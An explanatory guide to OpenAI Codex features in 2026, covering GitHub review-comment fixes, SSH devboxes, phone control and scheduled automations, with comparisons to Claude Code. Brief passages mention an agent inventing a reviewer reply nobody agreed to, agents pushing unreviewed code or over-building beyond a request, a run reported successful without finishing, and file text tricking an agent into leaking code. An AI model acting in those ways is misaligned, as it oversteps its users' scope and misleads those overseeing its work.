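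Only one of the nine plugins named in the announcement is for general office work, compared with seven of the 21 earlier plugins. OpenAI picked the nine with developers in mind, so the smaller share doesn't show that it was losing interest in office work.

Plugins for office software such as Slack or Google Drive can also be meant for programmers, so their presence in the catalogue doesn't show which users OpenAI had in mind. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI believed Codex needed the plugins for the clerical work developers have to do. VentureBeat likewise wrote that developers spend most of their time on coordination and gathering context, though it cited no figures.

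The April directory probably lacked Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records, and the data analysis tools Databricks and Hex. OpenAI added them on 2 June, when it released 66 plugins that each connect a single app, along with its first plugins for particular office roles. In April, a salesperson could let Codex read email and check a calendar, but Codex likely couldn't access the most important records for the job unless someone set up another connection.

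Employers narrow the choice further. UCSF, a medical university, lists only Outlook Email, Outlook Calendar and Teams as supported plugins for its ChatGPT Enterprise users.

OpenAI has since changed which plugins it features. Its developer documentation now highlights six, for controlling Mac apps, controlling the Chrome browser, editing spreadsheets, making presentations, analyzing data and handling work on GitHub. Only the GitHub plugin is specifically for software development.

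## Answering GitHub review comments inside Codex

Since the April release, developers can read reviewers' comments on a pull request inside the Codex app and ask Codex to make the changes.

In code review, colleagues read a pull request before anyone merges it. GitHub shows them the diff, a line-by-line view of what the author added and removed, and they can comment on any changed line. Some teams also use an automated reviewer such as CodeRabbit. The author responds to comments by changing the code or explaining why it should stay as it is, and the reviewers look again. A pull request may go through several rounds before someone approves it.

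### From a comment to a pushed fix

The developer first opens the project in the app and switches to the pull request's branch, which holds the changes the author wants to merge. The app uses the current branch to find the matching pull request, according to *Inside the Codex App Workspace* (2026), an independent guide published the day after the release. The developer also needs to sign in to GitHub's command-line tool, gh, by running `gh auth login`.

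The sidebar then shows the pull request and its feedback, and the review pane shows each comment beside the lines it concerns. According to OpenAI's *Review*, the developer asks Codex to fix particular comments, inspects the resulting diff, and then stages, commits and pushes the changes. Staging selects the changes to keep, committing records them in the project's history, and pushing uploads them to GitHub for the reviewers.

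Developers can also add their own comments in the pane. Codex uses these as guidance once the developer sends a message in the thread, such as "Address the inline comments and keep the scope minimal." Placing a comment on a specific line makes clear which part of the code a phrase like "the date problem" refers to.

The pane shows every uncommitted change in the repository, including the developer's own, so clicking "Revert all" to undo a bad fix could also erase unrelated work. It is safer to switch the view to the changes from Codex's last turn and revert one file or block of lines at a time.

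If gh is missing or the developer hasn't signed in, the pane still opens but may not show the pull request details. The developer could easily think nobody has commented yet. If the developer is on the wrong branch, the app can't find the right pull request. If the project isn't a Git repository, the app offers to create one, but a new repository would have no pull request to review.

The GitHub plugin doesn't remove the need for gh. According to *gh-address-comments*, the skills.sh copy of OpenAI's skill for this job, the plugin's GitHub connection returns comments as a flat list and loses part of the state of each discussion. Codex could then struggle to tell open requests from those the reviewer has marked as resolved. The skill instead has Codex read the discussions with gh, and run it with network access, which commands don't normally have.

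The feature depends on a Git repository and a pull request, so it extends Codex only within software work. For example, an analyst can't use the review pane to open a manager's comments on a report in Google Docs.

### An example with three comments

Suppose a developer at the invented company from earlier has written a fix for the customers who could not export their data. The pull request contains this function:

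```python
def export_orders(customer):
    orders = load_orders(customer)
    d = orders[0].date
    return write_csv(orders, start=d)
```

A colleague leaves three comments:

1. On the third line: "This crashes if the customer has no orders."
2. On the same line: "Please rename d to first_order_date."
3. On the last line: "Big customers will wait minutes for this. Should it run in the background and email them a link?"

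The first comment describes a clear bug. The code reads the first order in a list, so the program stops with an error if the list is empty. Codex can write a test with a customer who has no orders, watch it fail, change the function and rerun the test. The developer should still check whether such a customer gets an empty file or a message, since the comment leaves that open.

The second comment is about style. Codex can change the name in both places and confirm that the existing tests still pass. The reviewer will need a few seconds to check the change.

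Codex can't settle the third comment, because the reviewer asked what the team should build. The author has to answer that, and the answer depends on things outside the code: how many customers have that much data, whether the company allows emailed links to customer records, and whether the team wants to maintain a system for background jobs. Codex could help by timing the export on a large account, checking whether the project already runs background jobs, or drafting a reply.

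A good request would be "Fix the crash and the variable name. Leave the question about background exports to me." If the developer types "fix all the comments" instead, Codex may well build a background export system. The reviewer would then have to read several hundred lines instead of a four-line function, even if the team would have decided against the idea.

An earlier version of OpenAI's skill guarded against this. According to skills.sh's *openai-gh-address-comments*, it had Codex number the comments, summarize what each fix would take and ask the user which ones to address. Superset, which makes a competing workspace for coding agents, recommends this kind of workflow for comments that are "legitimate but mechanical". Its sample prompt also lets the agent reply with a reason for not making a change, which is risky for the third comment because the agent might confidently give the reviewer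 a reason that nobody on the team has agreed to.

The steps OpenAI lists end with the push, so the developer still has to go back to the discussion and reply to the reviewer's third comment.

OpenAI extended the feature when it merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app in July. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) lists pull request review in the side panel and editing within the diff among the new capabilities. Editing within the diff lets a developer change a word in Codex's fix without sending another request. The requirements stayed much the same, and later changes were small. In October, for example, OpenAI fixed the app so that selecting a review finding opened the correct line, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

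### Codex as the reviewer

Codex can also write reviews. When someone comments `@codex review` on a pull request, Codex reads the changes and posts an ordinary GitHub review, as OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* explains. A team can have it review every new pull request automatically.

This reviewer runs on OpenAI's servers and requires someone to connect the repository to Codex cloud and turn on code review for it. Signing in with gh does neither. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber who already used Codex in a code editor tried the command and got an error message about creating a Codex account and connecting it to GitHub (*Codex in Github Not Reviewing PRs*, OpenAI forum).

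Codex rates each finding from P0, the most serious, to P3, and posts only P0 and P1 findings on GitHub. *Four Surfaces, One Reviewer* (2026), another independent guide, gives data loss and login bypasses as examples of P0, and performance problems and the logging of sensitive data as examples of P1. The `/review` command, which checks changes on the developer's computer before they reach GitHub, shows all four levels.

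Teams can change what counts as serious by adding guidelines to AGENTS.md. For teams that want spelling mistakes flagged, OpenAI gives the example "Treat typos in docs as P1." Limiting reviews to two levels keeps them short only if teams add few such rules. In the export example, an automatic review might have caught the crash before a colleague saw the code, but it would normally have ignored the variable name.

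Any other request that mentions @codex starts a cloud task, with the pull request as context. For example, `@codex fix the P1 issue` makes Codex work on the issue on OpenAI's servers and push a fix to the branch if it has permission. `@codex check this` also starts a task, even if the person who wrote it wanted a review.

The cloud task is more convenient than the review pane because the developer doesn't need the project open, or even a computer with a copy of it. But a cloud task can put code on the branch before anyone has looked at it, whereas the pane shows the developer the diff before they push it. Reviewers who read the code can still reject it before the merge.

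### Do faster answers help reviewers?

The best evidence on whether reviewers keep up with AI-written code comes from a company whose developers mainly used Cursor, an AI code editor, and Claude Code rather than Codex. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests at this mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

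The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI. They accounted for company-wide trends by using colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months as a comparison group. Most of the analysis covers the 564 developers who were active in at least three months.

The average active developer's output more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably accounts for only part of this. The study's main estimate is that AI increased output by 46% at the level of use the company had reached by the end. That figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and some other statistical methods gave smaller effects.

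The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that the code was good, because teams revert only changes whose faults they notice and rarely revert code just because it is hard to maintain.

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month and handled most of the extra work by approving more pull requests without comment.

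The April feature could have only a limited effect at such a company, because it speeds up answering comments, and by the end only about one pull request in five had a comment from a human reviewer.

Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Codex might still shorten that delay if it comes from authors answering comments slowly, but the study doesn't separate the time authors spend on comments from the time they wait for the reviewer to look again. AI-written pull requests drew slightly more comments without going through more rounds of revision, which He and colleagues take as a sign of more effort by reviewers, not more rework by authors. If that's right, faster fixes would shorten only the smaller part of the wait.

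Meta's MetaMateCR system is closer to the April feature. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes how it writes a fix for each review comment that a classifier labels actionable. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw the proposed fixes. Meta solved this by collapsing the fixes in the reviewers' view, leaving the code's author to deal with them.

In the Codex review pane, the author asks for the fix and checks it before the reviewer sees anything, which is already the approach Meta settled on. So the feature should mainly save authors' time. Reviewers benefit a little when a small, correct fix arrives while they still remember the code, but they are worse off if authors push fixes without reading them or use the time saved to open more pull requests. That extra volume seems likely at a company that measures success by the number of pull requests.

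Using AI for review as well has not so far solved the problem of keeping up with AI-driven volume. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, a survey of 2,590 people published in November 2026, found that 82% had used AI for review, but its results did not support the idea that this removes the difficulty. Among those asked how they respond to AI comments on pull requests they review, 89% said they check whether the comments are valid, which adds to their work.

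Developers leave many of those comments unresolved. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) compared how often developers resolved comments written by different coding agents. They resolved 72.9% of those from GitHub's Copilot, slightly fewer of Cursor's, and the smallest share of Codex's. The ranking suggests that a team turning on automatic reviews should count how many findings its developers act on, but it doesn't show that Codex was wrong more often, because a developer may leave a correct comment unresolved.

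## Working on remote development machines over SSH

Since the April release, the Codex desktop app has been able to connect to a devbox over SSH and work on code that stays there. The review pane is only useful if Codex can open the project, so this matters at the many companies where the project isn't on the developer's laptop.

Companies use devboxes partly because a server can build a large program much faster than a laptop. The program may also need particular versions of a database and many libraries, which a company can install once on a standard devbox instead of on every employee's computer. Some companies also don't want source code or passwords for internal systems on machines that people carry home. OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026) gives much the same reasons. Coder (2026), which sells remote development environments, also warns that malicious text in a file could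 trick an agent on a laptop into leaking code.

An agent limited to the laptop can do little with such a project. The developer could copy the code over, but tests that need the company database would fail, and the copy would soon be out of date. Developers could already log in to the devbox and run Codex in its terminal, but without the app's review pane and parallel threads.

In February 2026, users asked on GitHub for Codex to treat the remote files as the only copy, run commands on the remote machine and connect to several machines at once. The feature request drew more than 560 votes, according to Vaughan's *Remote SSH and the App-Server Architecture* (2026).

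### How the connection works

People who use SSH often keep a list of their machines in a text file, `~/.ssh/config`. An entry looks like this:

```text
Host devbox
  HostName devbox.example.com
  User maria
  IdentityFile ~/.ssh/id_ed25519
```

The first line gives the machine a short name. The others give its network address, the account to use, and the file with the private key that proves who is logging in. With this entry, Maria can type `ssh devbox` instead of the full details.

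The Codex app reads the same file and lists the machines it finds. When Maria picks one, the app logs in over SSH and starts a Codex server there, which has no window of its own. The app sends her messages to that server and displays what comes back, such as replies, diffs and requests for approval.

Suppose Maria works at the invented company from earlier and wants to know how long the order export takes for a large customer. Her laptop has no data for large customers, but the devbox can reach a database that does. She asks Codex to time the export. The server on the devbox runs the command the model generates, and Maria reads the answer on her laptop, which has not run any of the company's code.

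A remote thread uses the files, credentials and tools installed on the remote machine, which can surprise people who have carefully set up Codex on their laptops. For example, the invented plugin for reporting customer problems starts a Jira server on the user's computer. To use the plugin in a remote thread, Maria would have to install it on the devbox and make sure the Jira server can start there.

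The language model still runs at OpenAI. Vaughan's *Codex Remote GA* (2026) lists an outgoing connection to OpenAI among the requirements for the devbox, so a machine cut off from the internet won't work. Codex also sends any code it reads to OpenAI in a prompt, so that code leaves the company's network. Working over SSH therefore satisfies a rule against keeping code on laptops, but not a rule against sending code to outside companies.

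OpenAI has since offered a different arrangement to developers who build their own agents. In its *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the harness runs at OpenAI, and the customer's machine runs only a small program that carries out commands and edits files. This doesn't keep the code private either, since the model still has to receive whatever it works on.

### Setup and common failures

OpenAI's *Remote connections* gives four steps for connecting the Codex app to a remote machine. The developer adds the machine to their SSH config file, then checks that they can connect to it from a terminal with a command such as `ssh devbox`. Next, they install Codex on the remote machine and sign in there. Finally, they open Settings > Connections in the app, enable the machine and choose a project folder.

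If the machine doesn't appear in the app, the SSH config file may contain only a pattern, such as `Host *.example.com`. Developers use patterns to apply the same settings to many machines, but Codex ignores them because a pattern doesn't identify one machine to connect to. Adding an entry with a specific name fixes this. By July, users could also enter a host manually, as Docker's *Connect ChatGPT to a sandbox* explains.

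A more confusing failure occurs when the developer can log in and run Codex on the devbox, but the app can't start it. The shell, which interprets typed commands, finds programs by searching a list of folders called the path. It may read different startup files to build that list, depending on how it starts. The app uses a login shell, which reads `.bash_profile`. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Remote Development* (2026) gives the example of a developer who has added Codex to the path in `.bashrc` but not in `.bash_profile`.

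Simplified Guide suggests checking for Codex with `ssh devbox 'command -v codex'`, which should print its location. But that command doesn't start a login shell, so it can succeed when the app would fail. For an account that uses bash, `ssh devbox 'bash -lc "command -v codex"'` is a better test.

The connection also fails if SSH prompts for a password, since the app needs to log in with a key. The devbox needs to be signed in to Codex as well as the laptop, and running `codex login status` on the devbox shows whether it is.

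### Devboxes, phones and OpenAI's cloud

OpenAI announced an alpha version of SSH connections on 16 April, which users had to switch on in a configuration file. It made the feature generally available on all plans on 14 May. A June version of the app fixed problems with installing Codex on remote machines and connecting to them, according to OpenAI's changelog. In July, the feature moved into the ChatGPT desktop app with the rest of Codex.

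Also on 14 May, OpenAI released a preview of phone control, which lets people direct Codex on their own computer from the ChatGPT mobile app. Codex could already run tasks on OpenAI's servers, so there were now three ways to work away from the machine in front of the user:

| | SSH connection | Phone control | Codex cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where commands run | On the devbox | On the user's computer, or a devbox connected to it | In an isolated workspace at OpenAI |
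| What has to stay on | The devbox, and the computer running the app while the user works through it | The computer, awake, online and with Codex open | None of the user's machines |
| Typical obstacle | A failed login, or a devbox that can't reach OpenAI | A laptop that goes to sleep | A project that needs something on the company's internal network |

Phone control worked only with Macs at first. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), Windows support followed on 29 May, and the feature became generally available as Codex Remote on 25 June. The user pairs a phone with a computer by scanning a QR code. A relay server then passes messages between the two, so the computer doesn't have to accept connections from the open internet.

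Closing a laptop is the easiest way to interrupt phone control. A Mac laptop stays reachable if it is plugged in with the lid open, but with the lid closed it also needs an external display. OpenAI provides a setting to keep the Mac awake, but choosing Sleep still cuts the connection.

A devbox doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In the arrangement OpenAI described in May, the phone connects to the computer running the app, and that computer connects to the devbox. If Maria's laptop goes to sleep on the train, her phone loses contact even though the devbox is still on. OpenAI does not say in the guide whether a task already running on the devbox would continue. Running the app on an always-on computer would avoid the problem and also suit scheduled work.

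Codex cloud does not need any of the user's own machines. Teams can supply a setup script that prepares the workspace before each task, according to Vaughan's *Codex Cloud Task Application* (2026). In September, OpenAI let Enterprise customers share reusable environments with colleagues. But Coder wrote in July that OpenAI's cloud environments could not reach a company's internal network, which would rule out Maria's export test. Coder sells a product in this area, and it also claimed that Codex users had to choose between their laptops and OpenAI's cloud, although SSH connections had been generally available for seven weeks.

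These features are easy to confuse. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex remote from different machine*, a user wanted to work from a MacBook Air on a more powerful Mac Studio. The app's settings showed the Mac Studio with a green dot, but new chats still ran on the laptop. The user discovered this by asking Codex to run `hostname`, which prints the computer's name. Another member explained that working on one desktop computer's projects from another requires SSH.

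That answer leaves out an option in OpenAI's guide, which is to open the app on a second computer and continue a thread from the first without SSH. Running `hostname` is a sensible precaution before asking Codex to change or delete anything.

### A plugin that creates the remote machine

The DigitalOcean plugin automates most of the SSH setup. DigitalOcean, which rents out virtual servers called Droplets, released the plugin as a public preview on 25 June. The user installs it from the plugin directory, signs in to DigitalOcean and types `@DigitalOcean create a new remote machine`.

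The user chooses a region and a server size, and Codex creates the server in the user's DigitalOcean account. It also generates an SSH key on the user's computer and sets up the login. Vaughan's *From Prompt to Droplet* (2026) reports a wait of about 60 to 90 seconds. Codex then gives the user a link to the app's connection settings, where the user still has to add the machine.

The plugin does this with an app integration, which saves the user from creating an API token, and a skill that takes Codex through the steps in order.

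The new server comes with Codex and tools for common programming languages, including Python, Rust and Go. DigitalOcean's *Codex Universal* describes the software as an approximation of OpenAI's cloud environment. Unlike a cloud task's workspace, the server belongs to the user's account and remains between tasks. The user can move an existing local thread to the server and continue the work there. They can also connect a Droplet they already have.

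DigitalOcean's *droplet-workspace* includes a warning that the server is billed by the hour until the user deletes it, so ending the conversation doesn't stop the charges. Codex can shut down servers on request, but someone has to remember to ask and to make sure the server is deleted.

Railway, another hosting company, has a similar shortcut. Its setup process adds its machine to the app's SSH connections and puts a remote project in the sidebar. Users of either service can get a working devbox without learning the SSH file's format, although they may need to understand it when something breaks.

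### Keeping the server off the public internet

OpenAI advises users to protect a remote Codex machine as they would any machine they reach over SSH, by using trusted keys, giving accounts only the permissions they need, and not running servers that accept public connections without authentication. It also advises against exposing the Codex server directly on a shared or public network.

The server runs commands and changes files, so a stranger who could connect without logging in might be able to do the same. When the app starts the server through SSH, only someone with a valid key can reach it that way. For reaching a devbox from outside the office, OpenAI recommends a VPN or a similar private network, which admits only approved devices.

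OpenAI later simplified this advice. In mid-May, OpenAI's *Remote connections* told users to have the server accept connections only from its own machine and to carry the traffic through SSH (port forwarding). By the end of the month, it no longer mentioned port forwarding and explained that remote connections use SSH to start and manage the server. Developers who start the server by hand still need to consider which network connections it accepts.

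Limited accounts protect against mistakes by an authorized agent. Codex's sandbox and approval rules still apply on a remote machine, but the account's permissions restrict the agent even when those rules allow a command. If the account can only read the customer database, a bad command can't delete orders from it.

The DigitalOcean image doesn't seem to follow this advice. Its workspace is in `/root`, the home folder of Linux's unrestricted administrator account, so Codex probably logs in with that account. The risk is modest on a new server that holds one copied project, but it becomes more serious once the developer adds passwords for other systems.

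### Remote access for people who don't write code

Most office workers have little use for SSH connections. Even if a plugin handles the keys and configuration, they end up on a Linux server that has programming tools but not their documents or desktop apps. The most likely exceptions are researchers and analysts whose data is too large for a laptop. They could describe a calculation in ordinary language and have Codex run it where the data is, but they would still need to know whether the method was right.

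Phone control is more promising. In a May post, OpenAI gives the example of a person who has just left a run of meetings and is about to join a customer call. From their phone, they ask Codex to go through Slack, email, documents and browser-based tools and write a short briefing on a support problem. This requires no programming, and setup takes little more than scanning a QR code. OpenAI reported more than 4 million weekly Codex users in the same post, but didn't say how many worked remotely or what they did.

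Two months later, ChatGPT Work gave many of these people an easier option. It can research a question and use connected apps from the web or a phone, without a computer running at home. Phone control is still useful when the material is in local files or a desktop program. Free and Go users also had phone control from the start, but OpenAI excluded both plans when it launched Work on the web and mobile.

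## Automations and scheduled tasks

Codex's automations run a saved prompt on a schedule. Since April 2026, they have been able to return to an existing thread instead of starting a new one.

### Fresh runs and returning threads

To set up an early automation, the user wrote a prompt and chose an hourly, daily, weekly or custom schedule, according to *Codex CLI Automations and Scheduled Tasks* (2026), an independent guide. The user could also name skills for Codex to load. At the set time, Codex did the work in a new thread and put its findings in an inbox called Triage.

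Starting each run fresh works well for a daily list of the previous day's failed builds, since no list depends on the one before. It works less well for waiting on an event, such as a reviewer's comment on a pull request. Codex can find the comment, but it can't tell whether an earlier run already reported it unless that run saved a note to a file.

A thread automation solves this problem by giving the model the thread's history along with the automation's prompt at each wake-up. The history includes the model's last report and the user's response to it.

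Codex can also schedule such work itself. For example, a user releasing a new version of a program can ask Codex to keep checking until the release finishes. According to OpenAI's *Automations*, Codex can write the automation's prompt, decide whether the automation should return to the current thread or start a new one, and change the schedule later.

| | Standalone automation | Project automation | Thread automation |
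|---|---|---|---|
| What it remembers | Nothing from earlier runs | Nothing from earlier runs, apart from changes to the project's files | The thread's history, which Codex condenses when it gets too long |
| Where it runs | On the user's computer, across one or more projects | On the user's computer, in one project's main copy or a worktree | On the user's computer, in the existing thread |
| Where results appear | Triage | Triage | The thread |
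| What it suits | Independent checks, such as finding old pull requests in several projects | Repeated work on one codebase, such as a daily search for bugs | Waiting, follow-up and reports that improve with feedback |

### Worktrees, and why the computer has to stay on

A worktree is a second working copy of a Git repository. Suppose Maria, a developer, is halfway through rewriting the order export code when a project automation starts looking for bugs. If the automation runs in her main copy, Codex may edit the file she has open or report her unfinished code as a bug. If it runs in a worktree, Codex's edits stay separate from her work until she looks at them.

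The main copy's one advantage is that it includes Maria's latest work. A worktree normally starts from committed code, so Codex could waste a run fixing a bug that she has already fixed but not committed. Worktrees also accumulate. An hourly automation can create 24 a day, and OpenAI advises users to archive runs they no longer need. A project without Git has no worktrees, so an automation there changes the files directly.

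Project automations run only while the computer is awake and the app is open, because the app starts each run and the project's files are on that computer's disk. They also fail if the user moves the project folder to a disk that isn't connected. OpenAI doesn't explain in its manual whether the app starts missed runs later.

OpenAI's *Automations* (2026), a beginner's guide from 23 April, says that local automations "work best when your laptop is awake and Codex is running", but both conditions are in fact required. In February, OpenAI had already said it was building cloud-based triggers so that Codex could work while the computer was off, according to the launch text quoted by alpha-insights.pages.dev.

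### Watching a pull request for a day

Maria has opened a pull request for the export fix and is waiting for the automated tests and a second review. She asks Codex to check the pull request every ten minutes from 9:00 to 16:50, or 48 wake-ups over an eight-hour working day.

OpenAI recommends a "durable" prompt for this kind of work, meaning one that still makes sense at the fortieth wake-up. It should explain what to do each time, what is worth reporting, and when to stop or ask for help. Maria's could read:

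```text
Check the pull request for the export fix every 10 minutes,
from 9:00 to 16:50 today.

Each time, look at the current review comments, the test
results and whether GitHub can merge the branch. Compare them
with your previous check.

If nothing has changed, stay silent.

If a test fails, read the new log and tell me the likely cause. Rerun the test only if the failure looks unrelated to our change, and no more than 3 times in total.

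If a reviewer asks for a change, link to the comment and
suggest a fix. Do not edit code, push changes or reply.

If you can't reach GitHub, tell me once.

Stop when someone merges or closes the pull request, or after
the 16:50 check.
```

The limit of three retries and the rule to stop after a merge come from *Codex babysit-pr*, a skill in OpenAI's repository. The skill also lets Codex fix problems and push the changes, but Maria leaves this out because she wants to see each diff before her reviewers do.

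Suppose a test fails at 9:40, a reviewer asks a question at 11:25 and a colleague merges the pull request at 14:55. Codex messages Maria at 9:40, 11:30 and 15:00, then stops. It has woken up 37 times, 34 of them without sending a message. If she hadn't set an end time or a stopping rule, Codex could have kept checking the merged pull request 144 times a day for as long as her computer stayed on.

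Maria should run the prompt by hand before scheduling it. Automations use the default sandbox settings, which may block the network access that GitHub's command-line tool needs. A test run would show any such problem while she is still there to fix it.

### How a long thread affects usage and errors

Silent wake-ups still use some of Maria's allowance, because the model has to read the thread and check the pull request for changes. In a thread automation, the model has more to read at each wake-up as the day goes on.

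A rough calculation shows how quickly. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the first wake-up sends the model 10,000 tokens, each check adds 2,000 to the thread, and each wake-up needs only one request. The last wake-up then sends 104,000 tokens, and the total for the day is:

48 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 47) = 2,736,000 tokens

With the same assumptions, 48 fresh runs would send 480,000 tokens, less than a fifth as many. The real difference in usage is probably smaller, because OpenAI can reuse some of its earlier processing when a prompt begins with the same text. Checking less often also reduces usage. A thread automation that wakes every half hour makes 16 checks and sends 400,000 tokens, about a seventh as many as 48 checks in one thread.

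GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent model, can take in 500,000 tokens at once by default, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*. At 2,000 tokens per check, Maria's thread would reach that limit after about five working days, and Codex would then have to condense the history. Within a subscription's allowance, OpenAI adds no surcharge for long conversations with this model, but they still count toward the user's limits.

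Codex can also repeat a mistake from earlier in a thread. Suppose the test at 9:40 failed because a server was slow, and Codex wrote that the test was unreliable. At noon Maria pushes a change that breaks the export, and the same test fails. The model now reads its earlier explanation just before the new log, and may dismiss the failure again. In a fresh run, it would have only the log. This is why Maria asks for the new log each time in her prompt.

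Condensing the history could make such an error harder to catch, since the summary might keep the conclusion that the test is unreliable but drop the evidence for it. The summary can also omit a correction the user made weeks ago. *Codex as a Proactive Teammate*, an independent guide to long-running threads, advises users to repeat important preferences from time to time. When a thread contains several mistakes, starting a new one with a short, checked summary works better.

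### A Friday review from Slack and documents

OpenAI's beginner's guide includes a weekly review written every Friday, which needs no code at all. Suppose an operations manager at the same company is organizing an office move and wants a review drawn from Slack and the project's shared documents. The prompt might be:

```text
Every Friday at 15:00, write a one-page review of the office
move.

Read this week's messages in #office-move and the documents
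changed this week in the "Office move" folder. List decisions,
missed deadlines and questions waiting for me. Link every item
to its source.

Check last week's open items again before repeating them.

If nothing needs my attention, write one line to say so. If you
can't open a source, name it at the top.

Stop after the review on the Friday following the move.
```

This automation runs once a week, so usage is a minor concern. The thread's memory is more useful here than in Maria's case. If the manager replies that a colleague already handles the furniture orders, Codex can leave them out next week. *Codex as a Proactive Teammate* recommends running several manual checks to build up such corrections before adding a schedule.

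In their prompts, the manager asks for a line even when nothing needs attention, whereas Maria asks for no message in that case. If one of Maria's checks fails, the next one runs ten minutes later. Without that line, the manager couldn't tell on Friday whether there was no news or the automation had stopped working, and the next chance to find out would be a week later.

Errors are also harder to spot in the review. Maria can open GitHub and see whether the tests passed. The manager can follow the links to check what Codex included, but the links won't reveal a missed deadline that Codex left out. If Codex describes the move as on schedule in the first week, it may also keep assuming so when it reads later messages.

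The April version needed the manager's computer to be awake with the app open at 15:00, even though Slack and the documents were online.

### ChatGPT's Scheduled Tasks

ChatGPT had offered scheduled prompts well before it absorbed the Codex app. OpenAI's *Tasks* (2025) describes reminders and news summaries that reached the user by push notification or email. Android Authority tried the feature and explained that tasks ran on OpenAI's servers, so the user didn't need to keep the app open. By June 2026 ChatGPT could also monitor websites and connected apps for changes. CMOtech reported that monitoring tasks kept information from previous runs and stopped when they met an end condition. They checked periodically instead of reacting to events.

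In July OpenAI brought these abilities together with ChatGPT Work under the name Scheduled Tasks. A task could now run once, repeat on a schedule, monitor for changes or respond to an event. OpenAI's examples included refreshing a meeting agenda from each week's Slack messages and updating a presentation when feedback arrived by email.

This removed the need to leave a computer on for work in online services. ChatGPT can now write the Friday review for the operations manager while the laptop is closed. Event triggers also avoid many unnecessary checks. If Maria only wants to hear about new review comments, ChatGPT can run when there is activity on the pull request instead of checking 48 times a day.

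OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, the help page as it stood in November, lists three apps whose events can start a task:

- Gmail can start one when a message arrives, with optional filters for the sender or subject.
- Slack can start one when someone posts in a channel, once the user has added @ChatGPT there.
- GitHub can start one after certain pull request activity, so Maria should check that test failures are included before relying on it.

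Companies that use Outlook and Teams instead would have to use a schedule or monitoring. Event-triggered tasks also require a Plus plan or higher, and users have to create them on the web or a phone because the desktop app can only display them. Zapier's guide called them "still a little glitchy" and recommended watching the first few closely.

With Scheduled Tasks, paid users can run a recurring task at most once an hour, so Maria's ten-minute check wouldn't be possible. A Plus user can have five active tasks, and a Business user ten. Event-triggered tasks can run up to 30 times an hour in total, and ChatGPT may group several events into one run. A task created inside a ChatGPT project can't read the project's files, even if the user put source documents there for the task.

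Some tasks also pause until the user returns, either because an action needs approval or because the user deleted the chat in which the task was created. The manager might delete old chats in March and notice only in April that the reviews have stopped.

OpenAI kept the two scheduling systems separate. According to the November help page, Scheduled Tasks run in ChatGPT and "Codex uses separate automations". A project automation that works on files on Maria's laptop therefore still needs the laptop. In February, OpenAI had promised cloud triggers for Codex, but it delivered them mainly to people using ChatGPT for other work.

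### How Claude Code Routines differ

Anthropic announced Routines for Claude Code on 14 April 2026, two days before the Codex update. *Thread Automations vs Claude Code Routines*, a comparison from that month, described the choice as memory versus reliability. Codex could return to a conversation but needed the user's computer, while Claude Code ran in the cloud but started fresh every time.

According to Anthropic's original documentation, *Automate work with routines*, each run of a routine copied the chosen repositories from GitHub, followed the saved prompt and produced a new session that the user could open later. A run could start on a schedule, after a GitHub event, or when another program sent a request to the routine's own web address. A company's monitoring system could use that address to start an investigation as soon as errors increased.

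Both companies' products have since changed, and Anthropic now calls routines "scheduled tasks" as well. The table uses each company's more recent documentation.

| | Codex thread automation | ChatGPT Scheduled Task | Claude Code scheduled task, formerly a routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | On the user's computer | On OpenAI's servers, unless the task needs the user's computer | On Anthropic's servers, or the customer's own |
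| What it keeps between runs | The thread, in condensed form when necessary | Monitoring tasks can use information from earlier runs | Usually nothing, but a run inside a Claude project can continue a thread |
| Shortest repeat interval | Minutes | One hour on paid plans | One hour |
| What else can start it | Nothing listed | Gmail, Slack and GitHub events | GitHub events and requests from other programs |

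The contrast in April was between two features, though Anthropic also offers desktop scheduled tasks and a `/loop` command, which both run on the user's machine.

Maria's example shows that a new Claude Code session can often recover much of the context it needs, because it can read the comments, test results and code changes stored on GitHub. It wouldn't have access to what Maria had said about them in an earlier conversation. Two updates to the same pull request also start separate sessions, which might suggest different fixes for the same problem.

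The Friday review depends more on remembered preferences, since Slack has no record of which subjects the manager finds unimportant. The manager could still write the main preferences into the prompt or a skill. That takes some effort, but they would be easier to read and correct there than scattered through months of conversation.

Anthropic warns that a cloud run marked as successful may not have completed its task, because the label only means that the session ended without a reported failure. If the user's GitHub connection expires, runs stop, and the task turns itself off after 72 hours.

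### Reported failures and the promise of "days or weeks"

Users have reported problems saving schedules and completing runs in Codex automations. In March, a Windows user reported in *Codex app Automations*, an OpenAI forum thread, that nothing happened when they entered a custom schedule and clicked Save. Another user wrote in *Possible bug* that test runs stayed in progress with no output, even after the user restarted the app and cut the prompt to the minimum.

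In the forum thread *Codex is unusable with automations*, a ChatGPT Pro subscriber reported that 12 automations on two small projects kept stalling or losing their connection. The subscriber had wanted agents that could run unattended and was considering other products. Running fewer automations at once reduced the errors, which suggests that the number of simultaneous sessions was part of the problem.

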